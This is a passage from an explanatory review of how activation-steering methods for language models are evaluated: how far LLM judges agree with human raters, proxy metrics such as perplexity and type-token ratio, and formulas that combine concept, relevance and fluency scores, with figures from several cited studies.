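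Steering and prompting also differ in the diversity of their output. On the three larger models, prompting produced a wider variety of individual members than multidimensional difference in means (0.78 compared with 0.63 to 0.70), but from a narrower range of categories (0.62 to 0.67 compared with 0.75 to 0.81). These differences partly cancel out in the total. Prompting might do better with other wording, since the prompts asked the model to talk about animals throughout but not to vary them.

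On those three models, prompting has the best combined score with or without diversity. On Gemma-3-1B, prompting outscores the single-direction version of difference in means on the three AxBench ratings, 0.61 to 0.41, but scores lower when diversity is included, 0.98 to 1.04. This reversal is weak evidence against prompting because the gap with diversity included is much smaller than the variation between concepts and data splits. The two totals are also averaged differently, because a single response has no diversity score.

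## How far the judges agree with people and with each other

A judge's rating stands in for a careful reader's opinion of a response. Researchers test it by having people, or a second model, rate some of the same responses. In these tests, judges have recognised incoherent text well, but they often disagree with people and with each other about responses of similar quality.

### Measures of agreement

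The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. It is misleading when most responses get the same score. Suppose a person and a judge each rate the fluency of 100 responses. Each gives a 2 to 95 responses and a 0 to the other five, but no response gets a 0 from both. They agree on 90% of the responses, although the judge has missed every response the person considered broken.

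Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their proportions of 0s and 2s but assigned them at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is substantial when kappa is above 0.60.

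A kappa near zero can also mean that the sample had too little variety to test agreement. In *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), for example, two of the authors each marked whether they accepted a judge's sentiment labels for 100 texts. Their verdicts matched on 98%, yet kappa was −0.01. The formula gives that value if each rejected one label and the two labels were different.

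For ordered scores, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In its linear form, a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap, and kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average gap to the average gap expected by chance.

Correlation measures how much two raters' scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores a constant difference in strictness, so a judge that rated every response exactly two points lower than a person did, on a scale from 0 to 10, would still have a correlation of 1 with that person. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

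### Tests against human raters

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* tests ratings adapted from AxBench against human ratings. The researchers drew 1,200 outputs at random from all their combinations of model, method and concept, and divided them among themselves to rate. They followed the same instructions as the judge, OLMo2-32B, and did not know where each output came from. The published counts cover 1,188 of the outputs.

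| Rating | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Instruction relevance | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |

Fluency scores matched exactly more often than concept scores and had fewer large gaps, but their kappa is lower because they varied less, so random scores would also have been closer together. The average gap was 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept. Calculated from the kappas, the average gaps expected from random assignment are about 0.44 and 0.96 points, respectively.

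Agreement was lowest on relevance, largely because in 176 cases the people gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the model defined the word "belief". The judge rated this as directly relevant, while the people thought the model had only elaborated on the instruction. If these cases counted as matches, relevance would have 993 exact matches, almost the same number as concept.

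Even so, all the judge's errors are on the lenient side. It gave the top relevance score to 72% of all outputs in the study, which makes it hard to tell good methods from adequate ones. This is partly because AxBench's relevance rubric covers only the topic. The leniency helps any method that keeps a model near the topic but makes it stop doing the task.

The researchers also rated the same 30 outputs, and their average kappa with each other was 0.82, higher than the judge's on any of the three ratings. They had designed the study together, though, so they probably interpreted the rubrics similarly. For toxicity removal, a simpler question, the judge's kappa with people was 0.856 on 200 outputs, and its scores never differed from theirs by two points.

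Raters from outside a project agree less. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated 296 outputs from four steering methods and the unsteered model. On the 94 outputs with more than one rater, people gave identical scores 71% of the time for fluency, 67% for relevance and 55% for concept. The rank correlation between people and the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was 0.548 for both concept and relevance, and 0.194 for fluency.

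The human raters gave 77% of the outputs the top score for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. The judge's average score was 0.33 points lower. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to the judge being stricter and to the human scores being clustered at the top. Clustering does weaken a correlation, but strictness alone would not. The researchers also told the human raters to ignore lists, headings and other formatting, because raters otherwise treated these as bad writing, but the judge's rubric has no such instruction. The judge may have marked responses down for formatting, or for stopping mid-sentence at the token limit.

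The two studies found very different results for fluency ratings, probably largely because they used different kinds of outputs. The 1,200 outputs included many in which steering had made a model repeat itself endlessly. The 296 came from methods running at their best settings, so most were readable. A judge that can recognise endless repetition but can't grade readable text would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

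Zhou and colleagues found similar results. They steered diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together instead of writing from left to right, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate fluency from 1 to 5. Two annotators then reviewed the judge's scores for 100 outputs, spread evenly over the five scores. After discussing their differences, they accepted 73% of the fluency scores, including at least 78% of the extreme scores but only 55% of the 3s. These figures may be too high, because the annotators approved or rejected the judge's scores instead of rating the texts themselves, and seeing a score can sway a reader. Even though both saw the same scores, they gave the same verdict on only 66% of the fluency scores before their discussion.

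### Two judges on the same comparisons

The fullest comparison between judges comes from Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered a model's answers to climate questions towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. They first tried ratings from 0 to 10, but these hardly changed with steering strength, so they showed the judge a steered and an unsteered answer and asked which emphasised a given value more, allowing ties.

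The net steering effect is the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other three, with a tie counting as half a win. If steering towards social justice wins 60% of comparisons on social justice and an average of 45% on the other three values, the score is 15 points. A method that only makes answers more opinionated, raising the win rate equally on all four values, scores zero.

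Pan and colleagues tested four ways of finding a direction for each value, each with and without a correction for overlap between the directions. Without the correction, steering towards one value also pushes the others. In addition to these eight methods, a ninth steers each value at a different layer. DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o both judged the same answers to 50 questions.

| Method | Score from DeepSeek-Chat | Score from GPT-4o |
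|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, corrected | 15.25 | 15.42 |
| Difference in means | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Principal component, corrected | 6.75 | 7.92 |
| Principal component | 5.33 | 5.42 |
| Single pair of prompts, corrected | 4.00 | 5.83 |
| Single pair of prompts | −1.67 | 3.67 |
| Classifier weights, corrected | 3.83 | 5.58 |
| Classifier weights | 1.50 | 8.08 |
| Separate layers | 2.75 | 0.83 |

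The judges agreed only moderately on single comparisons, giving the same verdict on 59.2% of 7,200 (kappa 0.393). When neither called a tie, they picked opposite winners 27% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, fell from 0.381 to 0.349 when calculated with partial credit for comparisons where only one judge called a tie. It would have risen if the judges had differed mainly over what counts as a tie.

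The best method came first under both judges, with almost the same score. The correction also helped for three of the four kinds of direction under both. The rest of the ranking differs much more between judges, and the rank correlation is only about 0.51. Uncorrected classifier weights are eighth under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o, and the correction improves them under one judge but not the other. A gap like this could be due to chance, since each method's win rate on the target values comes from 200 comparisons. But a study that used one judge would have reported one of these rankings without any sign that the other was possible.

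The main result held with two other judges. For difference in means, the gain from the correction was 7.4 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 9.5 with a small Llama model run locally, and 8.1 with DeepSeek on the full set of 200 questions. The Llama model's agreement with DeepSeek on individual comparisons was low (kappa = 0.353).

Pan and colleagues also tested the wording of the judge's question. DeepSeek compared corrected and uncorrected answers directly on 50 items. It preferred the corrected answer on 20 items when asked which "places MORE emphasis" on the value, on 24 when asked which expresses the value more strongly, and on 33 when told that one answer prioritises the value more and asked which. The researchers had balanced the items so that neither method should win, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that rewording a question can turn a minority into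 a clear majority when the answers are close. The test covered only the target value, on which the two methods were nearly level, and not the net steering effect.

People answered the original question for 240 comparisons. Their majority vote agreed with DeepSeek with a kappa of 0.51, while the three annotators who labelled every item agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.41. A majority vote can agree with a judge more than the voters agree with each other, because voting removes some individual mistakes. The researchers excluded a fifth annotator whose labels were almost uncorrelated with the other annotators' and the judge's. Excluding someone partly for disagreeing with the judge raises the agreement that the test is supposed to measure.

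The people also found a net benefit from the correction, but they saw it mainly on the target value, while DeepSeek saw it mainly on the others. On the target value, the people picked the steered answer in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, the rates were 14% and 12%. In DeepSeek's judgments, the steered answer's win rate barely changed on the target value (56.8% with the correction and 55.2% without it) but fell from 49.4% to 42.9% on the others. Ties count as failures in the human rates and as half wins in DeepSeek's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the people's choices are better evidence that the correction works than that it works by suppressing the other values.

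### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A judge that is often wrong about single responses can still rank methods correctly. Write the judge's average rating of a method as the method's true quality $q$ plus the judge's bias $b$ towards it plus random error. The measured difference between methods A and B is then

$$\bar r_A - \bar r_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{random error}$$

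The random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points per response, which is large on a scale from 0 to 2, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.16 with 50 responses per method. AxBench uses 2,500 responses per method at each layer, which lowers the standard error to 0.02. The real figure is somewhat higher, because a judge that misreads a concept may misrate all five responses for it in the same way. But the average gap of 0.15 between prompting and LoReFT in AxBench is too large for random judge error to explain.

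The bias term doesn't shrink as more responses are scored. If it is the same for both methods, it cancels, so a judge that is uniformly strict about fluency can still rank methods by fluency correctly. If it differs, it can reverse the ranking. Suppose A's true average is 0.80 and B's is 0.90, but the judge overrates A by 0.20 because of A's style. A then wins by 0.10, and every additional response makes the wrong result look more certain. A second judge with the same bias would also rank A first.

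What matters for a ranking, then, is whether a judge's errors fall more heavily on some methods than on others. Several known errors could do so:

- The judge can miss a concept that is there. AxBench's playground response got a 0 for concept, although a playground fits the target of enjoyable experiences. If judges overlook mild expressions of a concept, they underrate gentle steering.
- The judge can be less reliable about one side of a contrast. The annotators in the diffusion-model study accepted 99% of the judge's "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. With this judge, success at making text informal would be much more doubtful than success at making it formal.
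- The judge can fail to give a rating. In the toxicity test in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, the judge's own safety training often kept it from returning a relevance score. If this happens mostly with the most toxic responses, a method that often fails has its worst results left out of its average.
- The judge can prefer longer answers. Pan and colleagues checked for this and found correlations below 0.28 between the difference in length and the verdict. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length did not change their ranking.

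Prompting may have its own advantage in AxBench, because the prompt and the judge's rubric both contain the concept's description. A prompted model can therefore repeat words from the rubric, while a steering vector, which comes from examples or from a feature inside the model, may bring out the concept in other words. This biases the comparison if the description is only a rough label for the concept, but not if the aim is to produce what the description says.

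The validation studies do little to settle this. The human ranking in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* matched the judge's for all five conditions, but prompting wasn't one of them. The top condition also had a large lead. People and the judge both gave it 1.01, while the runner-up got 0.50 from people and 0.66 from the judge. The set of 1,200 outputs included prompted text, but the agreement figures pool all methods. Pan and colleagues had only DeepSeek judge their prompting baseline. The baseline scored 16.9 points and the best steering method scored 14.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepSeek and GPT-4o differed by more than twice that 2.9-point gap when they scored uncorrected classifier weights.

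### When one model family writes and judges

Language models often do more in these studies than rate the results. In AxBench, they also write the training examples and the prompts for the prompting baseline. If the model that writes the examples is from the same family as the judge, the judge may give higher ratings to methods that copy that model's style. Fine-tuning is the most likely to benefit, because it trains the model to reproduce the examples word for word. A difference-in-means vector keeps less of their style, because it uses the examples only to find a direction.

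Some evidence suggests that overlap between model families doesn't explain the main ranking. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a Mistral model wrote the training sentences, an OLMo model judged the outputs, and the tested models were from the Qwen and SmolLM families. Prompting and fine-tuning still beat steering at putting a concept into a text, as Wu and colleagues had found. But most language models may share a bias, such as one toward polished, conventional prose, which only human ratings can reveal.

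### Checks to report

A reader can judge how far to trust a study's ratings if the researchers report the following:

- how often each human score occurred with each judge score, and not just a kappa or a correlation, so that one-sided errors are visible
- how well people agreed with each other on the same responses, and whether they were independent of the project
- the average difference between judge and human scores for each method separately, including prompting and fine-tuning
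- agreement on responses from the settings that the study actually compares, since a sample full of broken text makes a judge look better than it is
- the complete ranking under a second judge from another family, and under at least one other wording of the rubric
- the number of missing ratings for each method
- which models wrote the training data, the prompts and the ratings

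## Perplexity, classifiers and word counts as cheap substitutes

A judge has to read every response, and its ratings can change with the model and the wording of the rubric. Many studies therefore use proxy metrics, which are automatic and take little compute. They usually measure fluency with perplexity and check for the target concept by counting words, running a classifier or comparing text embeddings. Several of these measures agree closely with judges, but the perplexity of generated text often does not, and its errors favour some methods over others.

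### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The scoring model reads the text from the start and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10. Garbled text should score high, because a model trained on ordinary writing gives its words low probabilities. But bad text can also be predictable. The table applies the formula to two invented texts of eight tokens each (the comma is a token), with probabilities that a scoring model might give.

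| Text | Probability of each token in turn | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrots are carrots are carrots are" | 0.001, 0.2, 0.01, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | 6.4 |
| "Carrots grow best in loose, sandy soil" | 0.001, 0.04, 0.1, 0.6, 0.05, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 | 9.9 |

The loop gets the better score because, although its first repetition is improbable, each later word adds almost nothing to the sum. If the loop ran to 100 tokens and each new token had a probability of 0.95, its perplexity would fall to 1.2.

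Averaging over tokens also hides isolated errors. If one word in a 128-token response becomes a thousand times less probable, the perplexity rises by only 5.5%, even if that word reverses the meaning. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this formally for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type confidently copies one string correctly at any length, there is another string at long enough lengths that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, when a long row of zeros ends in a single 1, the model gets that last digit wrong, but one digit hardly affects the average.

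### Generated text, fixed text and ratios

Steering studies use the word "perplexity" for several measurements. Most often, they measure how well a scoring model predicts the steered model's output. The scoring model can be an outside model or the same model with steering switched off. Steering must be off because a vector that makes a model write about carrots also makes it assign higher probability to text about carrots.

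Pan and colleagues scored climate answers this way and also had GPT-4o rate their fluency from 1 to 5. Mean perplexity was 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with ordinary steering and 2.60 with their correction for overlapping directions. The fluency ratings, in the same order, were 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00. The corrected method did worse than ordinary steering on perplexity and better on fluency, but both differences are tiny.

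Average perplexity can also hide which models steering has damaged. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), average perplexity rose on one of two datasets, mainly because it spiked in a single model. Reporting medians, or each model separately, avoids this problem.

Other studies measure how well the steered model predicts a fixed, human-written text. The model writes nothing in this test, so it cannot score well by repeating itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to test vectors that suppress fabrication. At a strength of −0.5, perplexity was between 5.2 and 8.0. At −1.5, it was about 14 for vectors computed at the end of the prompt, but 276 and 401 for vectors computed from the responses. Random vectors left perplexity near its normal value, so disturbing the activations did not alone cause the damage.

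However, the result depends on the choice of text. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) describes a test in which a vector from the word "worst" raised perplexity on positive film or product reviews and lowered it on negative ones. Both changes reflect the vector's intended effect of making negative wording more likely, so they reveal little about fluency. A corpus unrelated to the target concept gives a cleaner measure of damage, though it still doesn't show how the model writes.

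Many studies divide the perplexity of steered text by that of unsteered text. The ratio makes results easier to compare, because raw perplexity depends heavily on the scoring model and the kind of text. In *VISPA* (2026), a study of steering towards human values, perplexity was 13.98 without steering and 16.05 with it, a ratio of 1.15. The study calls this minimal degradation. The ratio alone would not establish that, but the study also reports how often responses repeat themselves or turn into gibberish, so the description may be right.

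### Where perplexity and quality part ways

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) found serious damage at that ratio. The study tested whether steering could leave a hidden mark that identifies a text as machine-written. Pletenev steered two small models and at first treated settings with a ratio of up to about 1.15 as fluent enough. One setting that steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language had a ratio of 1.15, even though one in ten responses had collapsed into a loop, such as "The singular and singularly singular singular and singularly singular". A separate scoring model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a ratio of 1.13, so the low figure was not due to the model scoring its own text.

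Gentler steering towards formal or complex language lowered the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90. Pletenev attributes this to more generic phrasing, so a ratio below 1 is not evidence of better writing. The study therefore measured how far perplexity moved from its unsteered value in either direction.

It also added a filter for loops. A response fails if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are distinct, and Pletenev excluded any setting where more than 5% of responses failed or were empty. The carrot loop above would fail because only two of its five four-word sequences are distinct. The filter removed two settings on Qwen, including the one with the ratio of 1.15, and none on Llama that had passed the perplexity limits.

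Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had met the same problem two years earlier in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, and used Llama-3.1-8B both to compute perplexity and to rate coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The two measures disagreed. The researchers suspected that repetition was the cause and set the perplexity results aside as not meaningful. Llama's coherence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the steered model. Error counts from a rule-based grammar checker also correlated with the coherence ratings, at −0.78 to −0.96, although the checker does not measure whether a text answers the prompt.

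Perplexity sometimes tracks judged coherence. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six personas, such as "humorous" and "evil". In both models, judged coherence fell faster when they steered towards a persona than away from it. Perplexity broadly followed this pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, but for Qwen2.5-7B it rose about equally in both directions. Validating perplexity on the Llama model would therefore not have justified relying on it for the Qwen model.

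Very large increases are easier to interpret. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) used GPT-2-medium to score 200-token explanations and counted every case in which steering raised perplexity by more than 100 points. Of the 942 cases, 915 came from a single trait in a single model. Of these, 30 occurred with three layers steered, 261 with four and 624 with five, and the median increase was 810 points. A change of style is unlikely to raise perplexity that much. But repetitive loops lower perplexity, so the same check could pass a setting that makes the model repeat itself.

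### Seven cheap metrics compared with a judge

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* has the broadest test of proxies. It covers three Qwen3 models (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3-3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. It applies five methods to them: prompting, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, ITI, CAA and Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that makes activations for ordinary text resemble those for text about the target concept.

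The 60 concepts are ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, plus five members of each. For every concept, a Mistral model wrote 400 training sentences. The models being tested then responded to short, neutral prompts such as "Describe a place", producing 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each combination of model, method and concept. A separate test used prompts designed to provoke toxic language and measured how well each method prevented it.

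Several metrics use Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a vector representing its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 for texts with very similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows how closely the rankings from five metrics matched those from the judge, OLMo2-32B.

| Metric | What it measures | Judge's rating | Rank correlation |
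|---|---|---|---|
| Concept similarity | Similarity between the concept's name and the response | Concept | 0.97 |
| Toxicity classifier | Share of responses that a trained classifier labels harmless | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
| Instruction similarity | Similarity between the prompt and the response | Instruction relevance | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio | Number of distinct words divided by total number of words | Fluency | 0.81 |
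| Perplexity | Predictability under OLMo2-13B | Fluency | 0 |

The other two metrics measure how similar a method's responses are to one another and how much steering changes the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Both rose with the concept rating. Responses about one concept naturally resemble each other, but the researchers also attribute the pattern to uniform, grammatically odd outputs that break down into repeating the concept's name.

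The type-token ratio tracks fluency well because it scores two common kinds of output correctly. Successful steering often made the model repeat the concept, which lowers both the ratio and the fluency rating. Fine-tuned models tended to write ornate prose with a varied vocabulary, which raises both. Perplexity is misleading for both kinds of output, because loops are predictable and ornate prose is not. In the invented example, the loop has a type-token ratio of 2/8, or 0.25, and the sentence about soil has a ratio of 1.

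Five outputs from the study show the same problem in real text.

| Output | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| A loop of "carrots are carrot" | 4.29 | 0.600 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as food | 5.15 | 0.542 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | −0.001 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 |

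The loop has the best perplexity of the five, and a well-formed question has the worst, because it is short and puts a word in an unusual place. In comparisons between methods, perplexity therefore gives better scores to steering that makes a model repeat itself and worse scores to fine-tuning for an unusual style. Scoring more responses would not remove this bias.

The type-token ratio ignores word order, so "soil best sandy carrots in grow loose" also gets a perfect 1, although perplexity would detect that kind of damage. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, since common words recur, so comparisons are only fair between responses of similar length. The researchers warn that it may not be sensitive enough for future methods that damage fluency in subtler ways than repetition.

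The correlations come from 48 averages, one for each of the eight models under each method and with no method applied. They show that a metric can rank very different conditions, but they don't show that it can rate a single response or distinguish two methods that perform similarly. Scores for single responses overlap widely. Concept similarity averaged 0.07 for responses with a concept rating of 0, 0.20 for a rating of 1 and 0.39 for a rating of 2, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15. A response with a similarity of 0.3 could easily have a rating of 1 or 2.

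A proxy can also agree with a judge because both make the same mistake. Instruction similarity, like the judge's score, can be high for a response that only defines a word from the prompt. A definition of "sound", written in response to "Describe a sound", scored 0.66, the highest of the published examples. Similarity can also be low for a good response, because a model asked to "Share an observation" can do so well without using any word close in meaning to "share" or "observation".

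### Counting words

Word counts are the simplest test for a concept. Bhalla and colleagues counted steering as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. One steered model named its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and then repeated the word until the end. This counts as a success, but its coherence rating was only 3, compared with 7 for a sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. For religion, they used a keyword detector, which would presumably also count one model's question about whether "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

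Word counts also miss paraphrases, such as a description of orange towers and cables across San Francisco Bay that never names the Golden Gate Bridge. Bhalla and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans, and so only sometimes produced the word "coffee". They reasonably treat this as an error in the label, but a reader might still accept a passage about roasting beans as a partial success.

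This rule may affect the ranking of methods, because a method that raises the probability of a specific word has an advantage when the test looks for that word. Among the methods that alter activations, logit lens and tuned lens generally had the highest success rates. Logit lens matches each direction in activation space to a single word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, and tuned lens is a variant with an extra learned step. Prompting still had the best balance of success and coherence, even though the 30-token limit worked against it. The researchers note that prompting's success rate approaches 100% as the text gets longer.

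A related measure uses word probabilities instead of generated text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) scores sentiment steering by the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words on held-out reviews. Like a multiple-choice score, this measure detects shifts too small to change what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model would write a positive review.

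### Classifiers, and probes inside the model

A trained classifier can recognise a concept in many wordings, but a toxicity classifier trained only on ordinary comments must still label a looping response either toxic or harmless. A steering vector that turned every reply into a loop of harmless words could therefore get a perfect score for removing toxicity. The correlation of 0.96 with the judge does not rule this out, because the judge's toxicity rubric does not score relevance or coherence either.

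In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by adding separate checks on the text. They steered verb tense and aspect, such as "drove" or "is driving". Their classifiers were highly accurate on ordinary sentences, but an output counted as a success only if it also contained a verb and passed several repetition limits. These checks still missed changes of topic. When asked three times for a random sentence, the unsteered model wrote about the sun or a new policy, but when steered towards the present tense it began all three sentences with "I am a 25-year-old". The researchers detected such shifts with BERTScore, which measures how similar the steered and unsteered outputs are in meaning. It averaged 0.56 for freely written sentences and 0.77 when the model had to put a given sentence into another tense or aspect.

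These classifiers are probes, which means that they take a model's activations as input instead of its words. If a researcher applies a probe to activations while steering is on, it partly measures the intervention itself. A linear probe computes a score $u \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$. When steering adds $\alpha w$, the score becomes

$$u \cdot (h + \alpha w) + b = (u \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(u \cdot w)$$

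If the probe direction $u$ and the steering vector $w$ come from the same examples, they usually point in similar directions. The score then rises with $\alpha$ even if the output text stays the same.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind on artificial data. They counted steering as more effective the closer it moved points to the centre of the target class, which is reasonable for a study of geometry with no text to read. They used a judge for open-ended answers from real models.

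Klerings and colleagues avoided the direct effect by feeding the finished text back through the model with steering off and probing the new activations. But these activations can still reflect general damage to the text. Pletenev trained probes on such activations to tell steered from unsteered text, after a program had paraphrased both. On Llama, the probes scored 0.86 for text steered with a random vector, 0.70 for formality and 0.59 for complexity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These probes were trained to detect any steering rather than a particular concept, but the result is a good reason to test concept probes on text steered with random vectors of equal strength.

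A probe's accuracy on ordinary text also does not predict how well its direction steers. Bhalla and colleagues had probes with 100% accuracy that steered poorly. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) directly compared probe accuracy with steering performance for several concepts and found a clear link only for truthfulness.

### Dividing the effect by the perplexity

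von Rütte and colleagues also made an early attempt to put success and damage into one number, the perplexity-normalised effect size. At each steering strength $\alpha$, they compute

$$E(\alpha) = \frac{p(\alpha) - p(0)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\alpha)\,/\,\mathrm{PPL}(0)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses in which a classifier finds the concept, and PPL is the steered model's perplexity on 128 fixed, high-quality conversations. The final score is the highest value of $E$ across steering strengths minus the lowest. Because these extremes are noisy, the researchers read them from a smooth curve fitted to the results.

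Suppose steering raises the concept's share from 0.20 to 0.70 and perplexity by 25%. Then $E$ is 0.50/1.25, or 0.40. A higher strength that raises the share to 0.90 but doubles perplexity gives 0.70/2, or 0.35. If the lowest $E$ from steering in the opposite direction is −0.10, the final score is 0.40 − (−0.10), or 0.50.

Measuring perplexity on fixed text was a good choice, because with generated text a ratio of 0.72 like the one Pletenev observed would have multiplied the effect by 1.39. But the metric measures success on text the model writes and damage on text it reads, so it can miss a model that predicts good conversations tolerably well but gets stuck in a loop when it writes. The division also gives the same score to a small effect with no damage and an effect twice as large with twice the perplexity, though a user might not consider them equal.

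Scores also depend on what the classifier measures. The researchers built one vector to make models refuse toxic requests and accept harmless ones. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.41 for this appropriate behaviour but 1.00 for compliance, because it mostly made the model either accept both kinds of request or refuse both. Measuring only compliance would have given a near-perfect result.

### Choosing a proxy

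Klerings and colleagues recommend cheap metrics for tracking side effects and a judge for final evaluation once the settings are fixed. The evidence supports that division, with different proxies for different tasks:

- To find collapsed text in a large set of outputs, combine perplexity, which detects garbled words, with a limit on repeated phrases, which detects loops.
- To compare the damage from several vectors before generating any text, measure perplexity on a fixed corpus unrelated to the concept, and include random vectors.
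- To follow a concrete concept as one method's strength changes, use embedding similarity alongside the type-token ratio, so that repetition does not pass for success.
- To detect a slight effect, compare word probabilities.

A comparison of steering with prompting or fine-tuning needs a judge, and ideally some human ratings, because these methods produce different styles of text and style affects the proxy scores. Claims about instruction relevance also need a judge, as do claims about a concept that no single word or well-tested classifier captures.

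A judge can also use less compute if it gives the score before the explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* used this order, which cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. With that paper's judge, scoring first also agreed more closely with human ratings than explaining first, which is the order Wu and colleagues use.

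## Combining concept, relevance and fluency into one score

To rank methods or choose a steering strength, researchers usually need to combine a judge's three ratings of a response into one number. AxBench takes their harmonic mean. Other studies use products, minimums or thresholds, which can change how the methods rank.

### The formulas side by side

For a response with concept score $c$, instruction relevance $r$ and fluency $f$, the overall steering score is

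$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is set to 0, the value $S$ approaches as a rating approaches 0. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possible combinations. Of these, 19 contain a zero and therefore score 0. The other eight score 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so no response can score between 0 and 1.

The table compares this formula with five alternatives. The product column shows $crf/4$, which runs from 0 to 2 like the other columns. The last column averages the concept score alone, excluding responses with fluency below 1.

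| Ratings (concept, relevance, fluency) | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Product | Minimum | Concept score above a fluency threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | dropped |

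With the arithmetic mean, a high rating can make up for a low one. A relevant, fluent answer that lacks the concept scores 1.33 out of 2, so a model that ignored the steering altogether would get two thirds of full marks. The fluency threshold leaves out relevance, so an answer rated 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets full marks.

The harmonic mean, the geometric mean and the product all rank single responses in the same order on this scale, but the gaps between their scores differ. When one rating of a perfect response drops from 2 to 1, the harmonic mean falls by a quarter and the product by half. The harmonic and geometric means differ more on finer scales. For ratings of 10, 100 and 100 out of 100, the harmonic mean is 25, the geometric mean is 46 and the arithmetic mean is 70.

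### Two methods that change places

Suppose half of method A's responses get (2, 2, 2) and the other half get (0, 2, 2), while every response from method B gets (1, 1, 2).

| Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Product | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept score above a fluency threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 |

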